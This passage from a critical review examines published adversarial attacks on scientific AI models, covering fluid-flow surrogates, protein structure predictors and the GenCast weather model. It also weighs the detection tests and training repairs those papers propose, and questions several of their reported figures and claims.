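The training profiles are all half-sine curves, so the 100 heating values rise and fall together, and a model cannot learn from the data what each one does alone. Suppose an output depends on the average of two heating values, 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂, and the two are equal in every simulation. A model that has learned 5.5h₁ − 4.5h₂ instead gets every training and test case exactly right. If an attacker raises h₁ alone by 0.1, the model's output rises by 0.55 instead of 0.05.

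S-DeepONet seems to have learned something of this sort. When the attacker could alter three inputs, about half of the successful attacks on it changed only heating values, and these moved the prediction by 43% on average. The search concentrated on the last few points of the heating profile, which have the most influence on the recurrent network's final summary because it processes them last. POD-DeepONet's predictions barely depend on the heating, with slopes for those inputs of about a trillionth, yet they are still accurate to within about 1.5% on the test cases. The heating must therefore have little effect on pressure and velocity in this benchmark, so the 43% change in S-DeepONet's prediction is very likely wrong.

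The limits on the attack were also looser than they look. Roy and colleagues list one average and one standard deviation for all 100 heating values, which let the attacker set any point to between 6,285 and 18,891 watts per square metre. At the last three points, the half-sine curve stays below about 2,000 even at full heating, so a separate range check for each point would have caught the replacement.

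Running the solver on 20 of the attacked cases would show how much of the change was error, and would take only 15 to 30 hours.

The physical meaning of the percentages is also unclear. In successful attacks at the 30% threshold, the pressure field changed by 51% to 73% on average. These cannot be changes in absolute pressure, because the pressures in the training data vary by only about 4%, from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals. The percentages probably refer to the scale from −1 to 1 on which the team trained the models, where zero corresponds to 100,415 pascals. On that scale, a rise from 100,800 to 100,940 pascals counts as a change of 36%. The team computed the clean errors of 1.3% to 1.5% in the original units, so "from 1.5% to 63%" may compare figures on two different scales.

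### The anomaly check and the missing temperatures

Roy and colleagues checked whether an operator might notice an attack from the model's output. Their test raises an alarm when an output lies more than three standard deviations from the average of the clean predictions. None of the successful one-input attacks raised the alarm, partly because most of them gave the model a normal operating condition and it returned a normal-looking field.

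Most attacks on more inputs failed the same check. With three altered inputs, 28% of the successful attacks on POD-DeepONet and 9% of those on MIMONet passed, but none of those on NOMAD or S-DeepONet did. With ten altered inputs, none passed on any model. Every attack that moved a prediction by more than 40% was on NOMAD or S-DeepONet and used at least three inputs, so by these figures the check would have caught all of them. That contradicts the abstract's claim that the most damaging perturbations are "completely undetectable by standard validation metrics". An attacker who knew about the check could search for large changes that pass it, but the team did not try this.

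The paper also warns that a reactor's digital twin could report safe thermal margins while the real temperatures approach the point of material failure. One of its illustrations shows a displaced hot spot in a temperature field, but the team scored the models only on pressure and velocity. A wrong velocity could lead to a wrong temperature, since moving fluid carries heat away, but it would take a further calculation to find the size of the error and whether the temperature would cross a safety limit. The statements about thermal margins are therefore inferences. The team also worked entirely with simulated data and did not test an operating plant.

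### Counting the inputs that matter

To explain why the four designs differ, Roy and colleagues introduce the effective perturbation dimension, which estimates how many inputs a model's output really depends on. For each input i, they compute a sensitivity sᵢ, the size of the change in the whole output field per unit change in that input. The dimension is then

d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

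If one input has a sensitivity of 1 and the rest have none, d is 1. With two equally sensitive inputs, d is 2² / 2 = 2, and with 100, d is 100.

A low d helps an attacker who can alter only a few inputs. Roy and colleagues prove that, for small changes whose effects on the field don't overlap, the best one-input attack does at least 1/√d times as much damage as an attack on every input at once. This minimum is 48% for S-DeepONet and 18% for MIMONet.

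The measured dimensions are below. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, which can be calculated from the other two columns and the number of inputs.

| Model | Effective dimension | Average sensitivity | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

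POD-DeepONet has the lowest dimension but is not the easiest model to attack. Roy and colleagues explain this by a second factor, the size of the sensitivity, which they average over all inputs. They also say the 32 output patterns cap the error. Neither explanation is convincing. The average for POD-DeepONet is low because it spreads the sensitivity of one input over 102 inputs, and the model's combined sensitivity is only about a quarter below that of the other models. The 32 patterns restrict the shape of the field, but the model can still multiply them by large numbers.

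A simpler explanation is that only one input matters much to POD-DeepONet, so an attacker gains little by changing others as well. This fits the success rates at the 30% threshold, where one-input attacks on POD-DeepONet succeed 24.5% of the time, the highest rate among the four models, and ten-input attacks on it succeed only slightly more often, at 29.6%.

The dimension also does not explain some differences between models. NOMAD and MIMONet have nearly the same dimension and average sensitivity, yet ten-input attacks succeeded 62% of the time on NOMAD and 36% on MIMONet. Because the formula uses only the model's own slopes, a low dimension can result from correct physics as well as from a fault, so it is not evidence of a bad model. If a flow really depended only on the inlet velocity, a perfect surrogate would have a dimension of 1. The measure is still useful for deciding which sensors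 to protect first.

### Attacks scored against the solver

Sun avoids most of these ambiguities by running the solver on each altered input. The experiments use three standard test problems. Burgers' equation is a simplified model of one-dimensional flow, Darcy flow describes fluid seeping through porous ground, and the Navier–Stokes equations govern ordinary fluids, here in two dimensions. The surrogates in the main experiments are Fourier neural operators, which represent a field as a sum of waves. Adesoji and Chen had already found in 2022 that the error of such models can grow sharply with the size of the perturbation, but for two of their three problems they approximated the correct answer with the nearest case in a stored set of solutions.

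For the one Navier–Stokes input that Sun displays, the attack increases the error between surrogate and solver from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of 7.6. These are absolute errors over the whole field, not percentages, so they show how much the error grew but not whether the prediction became useless. Over 20 inputs, the average error after the attack ranged from 127 at the smallest budget to 325 at the largest, which was eight times the smallest budget.

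The table compares attacks that aim to increase the change in the prediction, the error against the old answer, or the error against the new answer. Each score is the error against the new answer, averaged over the inputs, at the largest budget for that problem. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

| Problem | Aimed at prediction change | Aimed at old answer | Aimed at new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
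| Burgers | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes | 191 | 89 | 325 |

The Burgers results show that a test can be badly misleading if it targets the wrong quantity. When Sun raised the perturbation budget from 0.125 to 1, the attacks aimed at the prediction change kept producing an error of about 0.1, while those aimed at the new answer raised the error from 0.131 to 0.726. An engineer who used only the first kind might conclude that larger perturbations do no further harm. On Darcy flow, Sun also tried attacks that look for predictions that violate the governing equations. These failed to reveal the weakness, leaving the error at about 0.0245 at every budget.

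Sun's attacks need more access than Roy and colleagues' search. The attacker has to compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input, through both the surrogate and the solver. Few outsiders could do this, but an engineer who built the surrogate from that solver might be able to. The strongest perturbations for Burgers and Navier–Stokes were rapid ripples, which a filter might remove from real sensor data, though Sun did not test that.

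The three problems differ in how easily a damaging change can arise by chance. For the Burgers equation, many perturbations close to the most damaging one did similar damage, while for Navier–Stokes a small departure from the most damaging perturbation made the attack much weaker. Ordinary noise may therefore be a bigger concern for the Burgers surrogate than for the Navier–Stokes one, even though a deliberate attack works on both.

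Sun also proposes a measure of fragility that accounts for the physics by multiplying the surrogate's existing error by the difference between its slope and the solver's. The column surrogate that ignored changes in length was 15 kN too high, and its slope was off by 6.5 kN per centimetre, so the measure is about 98. If either number were zero, a very small change in the input would not increase the squared error. In Sun's experiments, this product tracked the damage from attacks more closely than the largest difference in slopes.

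### Repairs, and what they cost

The most direct fix is to train the surrogate on attacked inputs paired with the solver's solutions. Sun attacks a trained surrogate, runs the solver on the attacked inputs, updates the surrogate on the results and repeats. This cut the average growth in squared error under a later attack by about two-thirds for Burgers' equation, from 0.0092 to 0.0031, and by 82% for Darcy flow.

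The choice of answer for the perturbed inputs matters a great deal. When Sun added random perturbations to the Burgers inputs but kept the old answers, the growth in error under attack rose nearly fivefold, from 0.0092 to 0.0428. With the solver's new answers for the same kind of perturbation, the growth in error fell slightly, to 0.0080. On Darcy flow, however, even training with the old answers made the model more robust.

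Sun's repair has drawbacks. On Darcy flow, training only on attacked inputs made the surrogate less accurate on ordinary inputs, although it did better on unfamiliar ones. In a further test on Burgers, random perturbations with new answers gave the lowest worst-case error on familiar inputs, and Sun's attacks gave the lowest on unfamiliar ones. Computing gradients through a solver that advances in time also takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store the intermediate states of the whole run. For Navier–Stokes, Sun could run only six rounds of training. Those rounds lowered the average error on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets, but not on the other 30% or so.

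In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues try to make a DeepONet more resistant to attack within a fixed budget of 600 simulations. They train the model to solve Burgers' equation on 64 grid points, using active learning, in which the training program chooses which simulations to run next. The program starts with 50 simulations, attacks the model to find its weak spots, and adds 20 more simulations in each round, some near those spots and the rest ordinary. If the error on ordinary inputs rises by more than a tenth, the next round contains a larger share of ordinary cases.

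The other half of the repair is input denoising. A small network in front of the DeepONet compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers, then rebuilds 64 values from them. This should preserve the smooth shape of a physical profile better than a bump added by an attacker. The model learns how much weight to give the rebuilt profile and the original.

| Training | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
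|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added to 60% of inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Error under attack is measured against the solver's answer for the altered input. Much of the improvement came from the simplest change, which was to add inputs with random bumps, and the solver's answers for them, to the training data. This cut the error under attack by 63% without any search for weak spots, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

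The 0.83% average error in the last row looks too low. The attacker may choose a bump of any height from −0.3 to 0.3, including zero, so the largest error found should be at least as large as the error on the clean input. But the clean error is 1.21%, which suggests that the search missed the worst cases or that the two figures come from different inputs. The results come from single training runs on one equation, and the team tested the models with the same kind of attack they had used in training. The team calls the results preliminary.

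A realistic problem would need much more computing time. For the heat exchanger, 600 simulations would take 450 to 900 hours on the team's 16-core processor. The active-learning loop also retrains the model about 28 times, and both the retraining and the repeated attacks take additional time. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the method may require too much computation for detailed three-dimensional simulations.

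*StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using the residual, the amount by which a predicted field fails to satisfy the governing equations, so training needs no solver answers. For the equation −u″ = f, where f is the input and u the solution, the residual is −u″ − f. The method searches for an altered input that makes the residual large and trains the model to reduce the residual for that input. It also penalizes the change in the residual between the original and altered inputs, relative to the size of the alteration.

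This penalty does not discourage correct sensitivity. If f doubles and the predicted u doubles with it, a residual of zero stays at zero, so the model incurs no penalty however far its prediction has moved. If the predicted u stays the same when f doubles, the residual changes by f.

Huang and colleagues report that StablePDENet was more accurate on attacked inputs than either a DeepONet trained on the equations alone or a version of that DeepONet with ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean inputs stayed competitive on some of the test problems. The method doesn't need solver answers for training, but at each step it must search for a perturbation and evaluate the model on both the clean and perturbed inputs. Its theoretical guarantees assume that a field that nearly satisfies the equations is also close to the true solution, which is false for some equations because they greatly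 amplify small discrepancies. The team included one such case, the Helmholtz equation for waves, to separate the model's fragility from amplification caused by the physics.

Sun's Darcy experiments offer an indirect comparison. Training on residuals reduced the growth in error under attack by 59%, compared with 82% for training on solver answers. But Sun used the residual alone, as in the original version of *StablePDENet*, and did not test the later penalty on changes in the residual.

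Engineers could also run surrogates of different designs side by side and investigate when their predictions differ. Roy and colleagues suggest this because one-input attacks designed for S-DeepONet succeeded on the other three models only 2% to 6% of the time. The evidence for the other designs is limited. The success rates for attacks designed for NOMAD are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the team had only 11 to test. Those attacks also worked more often on S-DeepONet (36%) than on NOMAD itself (9%). Comparing designs should help most with faults peculiar to one model, such as S-DeepONet's response to heating at the end of the channel. It does not protect against a false velocity reading, because accurate surrogates will all predict the same wrong flow.

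## Protein models, where the true answer is seldom known

There is no solver to run for an altered protein, so finding its correct shape usually means making the protein in a laboratory and measuring it. The early studies of attacks on protein models skipped this step, so it is unclear how many of the failures they reported were really errors.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. A structure-prediction model such as AlphaFold or RoseTTAFold takes the sequence as a string of letters and returns coordinates for the folded chain. These models usually also take an alignment, a stack of related sequences that a program fetches from public databases. The alignment helps because positions that tend to mutate together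 across many species probably touch in the folded protein.

### A small change in, a large change out

Researchers who attack these models usually define a small change with BLOSUM62, a table of scores based on how often one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. If B is the score for a pair of amino acids, the distance between an original sequence s and an altered sequence s′ is

D = Σ [B(sᵢ, sᵢ) − B(sᵢ, sᵢ′)]

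Replacing isoleucine with the similar valine scores 4 − 3 = 1. Replacing tryptophan, the largest amino acid, with glycine, the smallest, scores 11 − (−2) = 13. The score is an average over many proteins, so a substitution gets the same score on a protein's loose surface as in its tightly packed core. A change with serious effects can also score low. For example, the mutation behind sickle cell anemia, which replaces one glutamate in hemoglobin with valine, scores only 7.

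The usual measure of the change in the output is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. A program lays one structure over the other as closely as it can, measures the distance d between each pair of matching residues, and computes

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

RMSD is measured in angstroms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Bonded atoms are typically 1 to 2 Å apart. Because the formula squares the distances, a few residues that move far can account for most of the RMSD. If 270 residues of a 300-residue protein don't move and the other 30, in a loose tail, shift by 30 Å, the RMSD is about 9.5 Å.

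### The first attacks

In *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021), Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues attacked RoseTTAFold on ten natural proteins. For each protein, they searched for a sequence within 20 BLOSUM62 units of the original whose predicted structure was as far as possible from the original prediction. The changes moved the predictions by between 0.119 Å and 34.162 Å, and by more than 5 Å for eight of the ten proteins.

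Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, used a much cruder search on 111 human and viral proteins connected with COVID-19. They generated 20 random variants of each protein, with at most five altered residues and a BLOSUM62 distance of at most 20 from the original, and kept the one that changed AlphaFold's predicted structure most. The average RMSD between the original and changed predictions was 14.78 Å. AlphaFold reports its confidence in each residue on a scale from 0 to 100, but these scores gave little warning of the changes. For one human protein of 313 residues, the predicted structure moved by 14.4 Å while the average confidence rose from 80.2 to 80.6.

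Twenty tries is a tiny sample, because a protein of average length in this study, 411 residues, has about 2 × 10¹⁷ variants with five altered residues, before the BLOSUM62 limit excludes any. Yet for the five proteins that the paper describes in detail, the average random variant moved the prediction 60% to 70% as far as the worst one did. Either almost any such change shifts AlphaFold's prediction substantially, or much of the RMSD comes from loose parts of the protein that have no fixed position to predict. Two of the five proteins had an average confidence below 70 before any attack, which often indicates such parts. Comparing two predictions of the same unaltered sequence would help to separate these explanations.

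Both studies measured only how much the prediction changed. In *AF2-Mutation*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead compared AlphaFold2's predictions with measured structures, using proteins from CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind prediction contest. They chose three residues to alter in each protein by differential evolution, the same kind of search that Roy and colleagues ran on the heat exchanger. Their score, lDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and compares distances between nearby atoms, so a swinging tail affects it much less than it affects RMSD.

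Replacing three residues lowered the score by 4.4 points on average. Attacks that could also delete and insert residues lowered it by 10.76 points on average and by 46.61 in the worst case. Two of the replacement attacks made the prediction more accurate.

The alignment explains much of how these attacks work. Rebuilding it for every candidate would have taken too long, so Yuan and colleagues patched the original alignment during the search and rebuilt it only for the final sequence. With the patched alignment, the mixed attack seemed to lower the score by 33.28 points. About two-thirds of that loss disappeared once AlphaFold2 received the rebuilt alignment. The comparison with random mutations is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues report that their search lowered the score by 7.03 points more than random replacements did, which is more than the whole 4.4-point loss. Taken literally,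 these figures imply that random mutations improved the predictions, so the two figures may come from different alignments.

### When a large change is correct

AF2-Mutation scores its predictions for mutated proteins against the structures of the unaltered proteins. If a mutation really changes a protein's shape, a model that predicts the change correctly gets a worse score.

Jha and colleagues defend the assumption that similar sequences have similar structures by citing surveys of natural proteins, in which two proteins that share half their residues typically align to within about 1 Å. But natural selection has had a long time to remove harmful substitutions from these proteins, and those are the substitutions an attacker looks for. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a small change occasionally alters an entire fold, but consider this rare.

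*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) cites earlier estimates that 50% to 80% of single mutations leave a protein's structure largely intact. If that applied independently to each of five random substitutions, all five would leave the structure largely intact only 3% to 33% of the time. The BLOSUM62 limit favours milder substitutions, so the true odds are probably better. Even when the structure does change, a shift of 30 Å across a whole protein is hard to believe, because most real changes are local. That judgement doesn't give an error for any particular protein, though.

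AF2-Mutation treats large changes in the predicted structures of the contest proteins as failures of AlphaFold2. For SPNS2, a protein Yuan and colleagues studied separately, the paper instead presents the attack as a way to find residues that matter to the real structure, and suggests that the altered prediction may show another shape the protein can adopt.

A laboratory could settle individual cases by making the altered protein and measuring its structure. The predicted change would be an error if the structure matched the original, and correct if it matched the new prediction. The altered protein might not fold, and then no single set of coordinates would be correct. A cheaper spectroscopic test could at least detect a failure to fold.

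### What the 0.917 correlation adds

Jha and colleagues do bring in some laboratory data. They report a correlation of 0.917 between how far an attack moved a prediction and how far the original prediction already was from the measured structure. Only eight of their ten proteins had a measured structure:

| Protein | Error before the attack (Å) | Shift under attack (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| PAPS synthetase 1 | 0.922 | 0.119 |
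| Purine biosynthesis enzyme | 1.299 | 0.730 |
| Stimulator of interferon | 4.112 | 5.026 |
| Magnesium transporter | 7.593 | 6.760 |
| TRPM8 ion channel | 10.933 | 19.001 |
| Copper transporter | 12.355 | 8.495 |
| Sodium channel | 25.453 | 15.361 |
| Patched homolog 1 | 37.276 | 34.162 |

The 34 Å shift therefore happened to a prediction that was already wrong by 37 Å. The two predictions that were accurate before the attack hardly moved. The attack shows that RoseTTAFold's bad predictions are unstable, but in this sample it did not turn a good prediction into a bad one.

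The correlation also depends heavily on one protein, patched homolog 1, and falls to 0.77 without it. Even so, attacks may have a practical use, since a researcher without a measured structure could treat an unstable prediction as a warning. The correlation cannot show that the predictions for the altered sequences are wrong, because nobody measured those proteins' structures.

### Newer models that respond too little

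Liu and colleagues got the missing answers from published crystal structures, without new laboratory work. They collected 6,967 pairs, each consisting of an original protein and a version with one mutation. Each original had at least five separate structures, which differ slightly from one another. The team divided the structural change caused by each mutation by this ordinary variation. The ratio averaged about 2 at the mutated residue and fell to nearly 1 within 12 to 15 Å.

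AlphaFold3 was then used to predict the mutants' structures. Across all the pairs, the predicted and measured changes at the mutated residue correlated at about 0.55. For the mutations with the largest real effects, the correlation dropped to about 0.2, and keeping only high-confidence predictions did not raise it. AlphaFold3 tended to predict a structure close to that of the original protein. Boltz-2, a newer model with a similar design, gave similar results.

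This is the same fault as in the column surrogate that ignored a change in length, and the opposite of what the early attacks seemed to show. The difference is probably due in large part to the choice of proteins. Liu and colleagues' proteins have all been crystallized several times, so they are mostly rigid and well studied, while AlphaFold predicted many of the proteins in the COVID-19 set with low confidence. The crystal data are also biased, because a mutant that fails to fold is unlikely to crystallize and so drops out of the sample.

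Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, such as a drug. They made changes drastic enough that the outcome can be predicted from chemistry. In one test, they replaced all 11 residues in the enzyme CDK2 whose side chains touch its natural partner, ATP. Filling the site with phenylalanine, a bulky residue, is a change of 77 BLOSUM62 units, nearly four times the limit used in the early attacks. As a check, the team simulated the physics of each altered pair.

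| Binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All place ATP correctly |
| All glycine (side chains removed) | 42% | All keep the same binding mode |
| All phenylalanine (site filled) | 0% | Two keep ATP entirely in the site, two shift it but stay near |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP stays in the original site |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP still binds fairly often in the simulation. The other two rows show clear failures, and several of those predictions had overlapping atoms. The simulations are approximations, but they would have to be very wrong for ATP to bind stably where they show 0%.

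The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP. Three of the four models made the same mistake on another enzyme, MEK1, which was not in that data. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. For each type of disruption, AlphaFold3 kept more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly in the same position.

The alignment is a likely cause here too. After 11 substitutions, a database search still finds the same relatives of CDK2, so most of the model's input is unchanged.

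A model that is too sensitive to small changes can also appear to get the physics right. When Masters and colleagues added one methyl group to a glucose molecule, the model Chai-1 moved the molecule out of its binding site, and they judged that it had responded as expected. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, and the binding collapsed only when a second was added.

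The weakness persists in 2026, at least in that models fail to respond to changes that matter. Lu and Huang (2026) still treat it as unsolved in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, and *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy depends strongly on how closely a new case resembles the training data. It is less clear whether the newest models also overreact to a few substitutions, because the studies that reported this used RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2.

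### When a prediction chooses the next experiment

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have worked on automating the design of antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. *Adversarial Attacks against AI-driven Experimental Peptide Design Workflows*, by Ramanathan and Jha, describes a four-step loop. A generative model proposes peptides. Simulations, along with a model trained to predict their outcomes, estimate how each peptide affects a cell membrane. Robots test the peptides on bacteria, and another model uses the results to select which amino acids to change next.

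Ramanathan and Jha altered two residues in each of several such peptides, and RoseTTAFold predicted visibly different structures. These peptides have only 14 to 16 residues, so two changes affect about an eighth of the chain, compared with roughly 1% in the COVID-19 study. The paper suggests that either the network or the peptides may be fragile. Only an experiment can show which explanation is right, but the second is quite plausible because many short peptides have no stable shape in water.

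The paper warns that an attacker who changed a couple of amino acids during synthesis could cause "a complete failure" of the design process without the scientists noticing. This is a forecast that the paper did not test by attacking a working laboratory. The robots in the loop also test real peptides, which is a safeguard that a purely computational design process lacks. If a model wrongly ranks a useless peptide highly, one experiment exposes the error.

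A good peptide that the model rejects is harder to notice. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidates would work and the laboratory can test 50. If a corrupted model ranks four of the ten too low to test, the laboratory finds at most six, and no experiment shows that it missed the other four. If an attacker tampers with the synthesis instead, the robot tests one peptide, the database records the result under another, and the last model in the loop is trained on the false record.

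Ramanathan and Jha also suggest that someone could plant a backdoor in a folding model by altering public databases. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that falsified database records can redirect protein design models that otherwise seem to behave largely as normal.

Ordinary model errors already waste experiments. Lu and Huang show that many designs that pass a common AlphaFold3 score threshold do not bind their targets in the laboratory, and *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* warns that such errors can make drug developers lose considerable time and money. But a model that gets details wrong can still be useful for choosing experiments. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites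 earlier trials in which searches based on AlphaFold2's structures found new binding molecules about as well as searches based on measured structures.

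## Altered observations in weather forecasting

Forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, so they can easily measure the error in one made from falsified observations. It is much harder to tell whether the error came from a weakness in the AI model or whether any model would have gone wrong with the same data.

### From scattered readings to a grid

Weather models start from a grid of values that covers the globe, but stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites rarely take their readings at the grid points. Data assimilation estimates the values for the whole grid. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes it as a balance between two errors. The observation error is how far the estimate is from the readings, and the background error is how far it is from a short forecast made from the previous estimate. A program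 adjusts the estimate until it fits the readings and the forecast as well as their expected errors allow.

For a single temperature, this comes down to a weighted average:

estimate = b + w(o − b), where w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here b is the short forecast, o is the observation, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. Suppose the forecast is 20.0 °C and is typically wrong by 1 °C, while a satellite gives 21.0 °C and is typically wrong by 2 °C. Then w is 1/5 and the estimate is 20.2 °C. An attacker who raises the satellite's reading by 0.2 °C moves the estimate by only 0.04 °C. In practice, assimilation also spreads each reading to neighbouring points and related variables, so a false temperature can alter the wind estimate.

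Satellites supply nearly 90% of the observations used in weather forecasting. Quality control rejects readings that differ too much from nearby readings, earlier readings or the best available estimate. If an attacker shifted the readings of an instrument that is often wrong by 2 °C by only 0.2 °C, the change would probably pass these checks.

### Each forecast becomes the next input

GenCast, an AI forecasting model from Google, takes two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours after the later one. It starts from random noise and refines it over many passes into a plausible next state. It produces an ensemble of forecasts by starting from different noise each time. To forecast further ahead, GenCast uses its own prediction as an input, so a ten-day forecast takes 20 rounds.

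An error in the starting grid therefore carries over from each round to the next. An error of 0.04 °C that grew by half each round would reach 0.2 °C after four rounds and 133 °C after 20. Real errors level off long before that, once two forecasts differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days in the same season. Growth also depends on the pattern of the error across the grid, and an attacker can use the gradient to look for a pattern that grows quickly in a chosen place.

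### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to cause economic damage with false wind forecasts, spread alarm with invented disasters, or hide a real disaster so that people don't prepare. The attacker has white-box access to GenCast and can make slight changes to the finished grid. This access is a reasonable assumption because the developers of many leading models, including ECMWF's, have published the parameters. A black-box attack would be very slow, since a service that runs its model every 12 hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 queries.

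Calculating a gradient through all of GenCast's refinement passes takes too much computation, so the team approximated them with two passes. They drew new random noise in each of 50 rounds, so that the attack would not depend on one particular draw, and scaled the changes back whenever they exceeded the limit. With a cruder, single-pass approximation, the effect on forecast rainfall dropped by about two-thirds.

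The team randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, with random dates in 2022. For each, they altered the two input states so that the forecast for two days later would show extreme wind, heat or rain. They based the threshold for "extreme" on the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures from the seasonal norm.

| Variable | Rise in noise needed to reach the threshold | Average change at the maximum rise of 0.25% | Chance of detection |
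|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The added wind alone is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Two earlier attacks on the same type of model, AdvDM (designed for image generators) and DP-Attacker (designed for robot controllers), did much worse. Neither reached the thresholds for wind or rain within the limit, and only DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold. Attacks on cities farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise.

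To test whether the attack could hide real events, the team altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three historical disasters. For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the forecast rain disappeared from the target region, and the intermediate forecasts showed the storm dropping its rain at sea. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave overshot, producing forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

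For Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans in 2005, the attack lowered the predicted wind at the original landfall and raised it at another point, and the forecast track moved there. The team traced the track by the lowest air pressure, which the attack had not targeted, so the whole storm seems to have moved in the forecast. The three chosen cases show that concealment is possible in GenCast, but not how often it would succeed.

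### What the 0.1% refers to

Imgrund and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements". This percentage is a rise in the noise level, not the share of readings altered. The attack can alter values across the whole grid, which has 65,160 points and more than five million values in each state.

The squares of independent errors add, so an added error of size ε raises the total from σ_b to √(σ_b² + ε²). If the typical background error is 1 °C, adding 0.04 °C raises the total to 1.0008 °C, or by 0.08%. The perturbation is thus about 4% of the usual error, and about 7% at the maximum. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran the attack in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* with the original limit, which they give as 0.07 in normalized units. This fits the reading that the maximum is about 7% of the usual error.

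These changes are still small. Imgrund and colleagues compare them to tampering with one satellite, since about 100 satellites contribute data and the average one should account for more than 1% of the observation error. But accounting for that share of the error doesn't mean a satellite would give an attacker control over wind and temperature at every height. Many weather satellites measure radiation, and assimilation combines those measurements with other data to estimate wind and temperature.

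Timing is another obstacle. The attack computes its pattern from the finished grid, which already contains the readings from all other sources. Someone tampering with a satellite would have to predict that grid before it existed and work out which false readings would produce the right changes after assimilation. The team acknowledges that a real attacker controls only the raw observations, but argues that its strict noise limit keeps the scenario realistic. The limit makes the size of the changes plausible, but an attacker might still be unable to produce the pattern.

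The detection figures come from a statistical test that compares the variance of the noise in the grid with its normal value. The team assumed that the normal variance is constant and exactly known, which gives the defender an advantage. The two older attacks needed much more noise to reach the thresholds, so the same test detected them more than 95% of the time, except when DP-Attacker altered temperature (46%).

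The detection rates were low partly because the test was strict. A test for excess variance flags altered grids at least as often as clean ones, so a detection rate of 0.20% means that it would flag at most one clean grid in 500. A test that allowed more false alarms would catch more attacks. The test used here also measures only the amount of noise and ignores its pattern. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although extreme rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. A check for such patterns might detect more attacks, at least until attackers adapted to it.

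### Would a physics-based model change too?

Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Ueyama and colleagues tested whether a physics-based model started from the altered grid would also shift Katrina's forecast position. If it did, the attack would mainly be a case of falsified input, and conventional forecasting would be vulnerable too. If only GenCast's forecast shifted, the cause would be the model's fragility.

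Altered observations would probably change a physics-based model's forecast somewhat. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny differences in such models grow quickly in areas of convection and reach the largest planetary scales after about two weeks. AI models lack the fastest part of this growth, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger differences grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. However, an attacker needs the forecast to change in a chosen way, over a chosen city, within two days, and sensitivity to small differences does not by itself give that control.

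Small changes to a forecast's starting state can also steer physics-based models to some extent. Researchers interested in weather control have long looked for small changes that would weaken a storm in a physics-based simulation. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used AI models to compute fast-growing changes to the starting state of typhoon forecasts. These changes also grew substantially in physics-based models and strongly affected the predicted tracks. Some of the patterns an attacker finds in an AI model may therefore be real sensitivities of the atmosphere.

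The rerun by Ueyama and colleagues gives reasons for doubt. They tried the attack on all 219 events in 2022 that met their threshold for extreme rain, altering only temperature and wind, and examined the 12-hour forecast. On average, the attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target area, and it brought every targeted point below the threshold. But in some cases, particularly in India and Mozambique, the rain nearly vanished without affecting neighbouring areas, which the team considers unrealistic. When they applied the altered states to GraphCast, another AI model from Google, the forecast rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but not enough in one from Japan.

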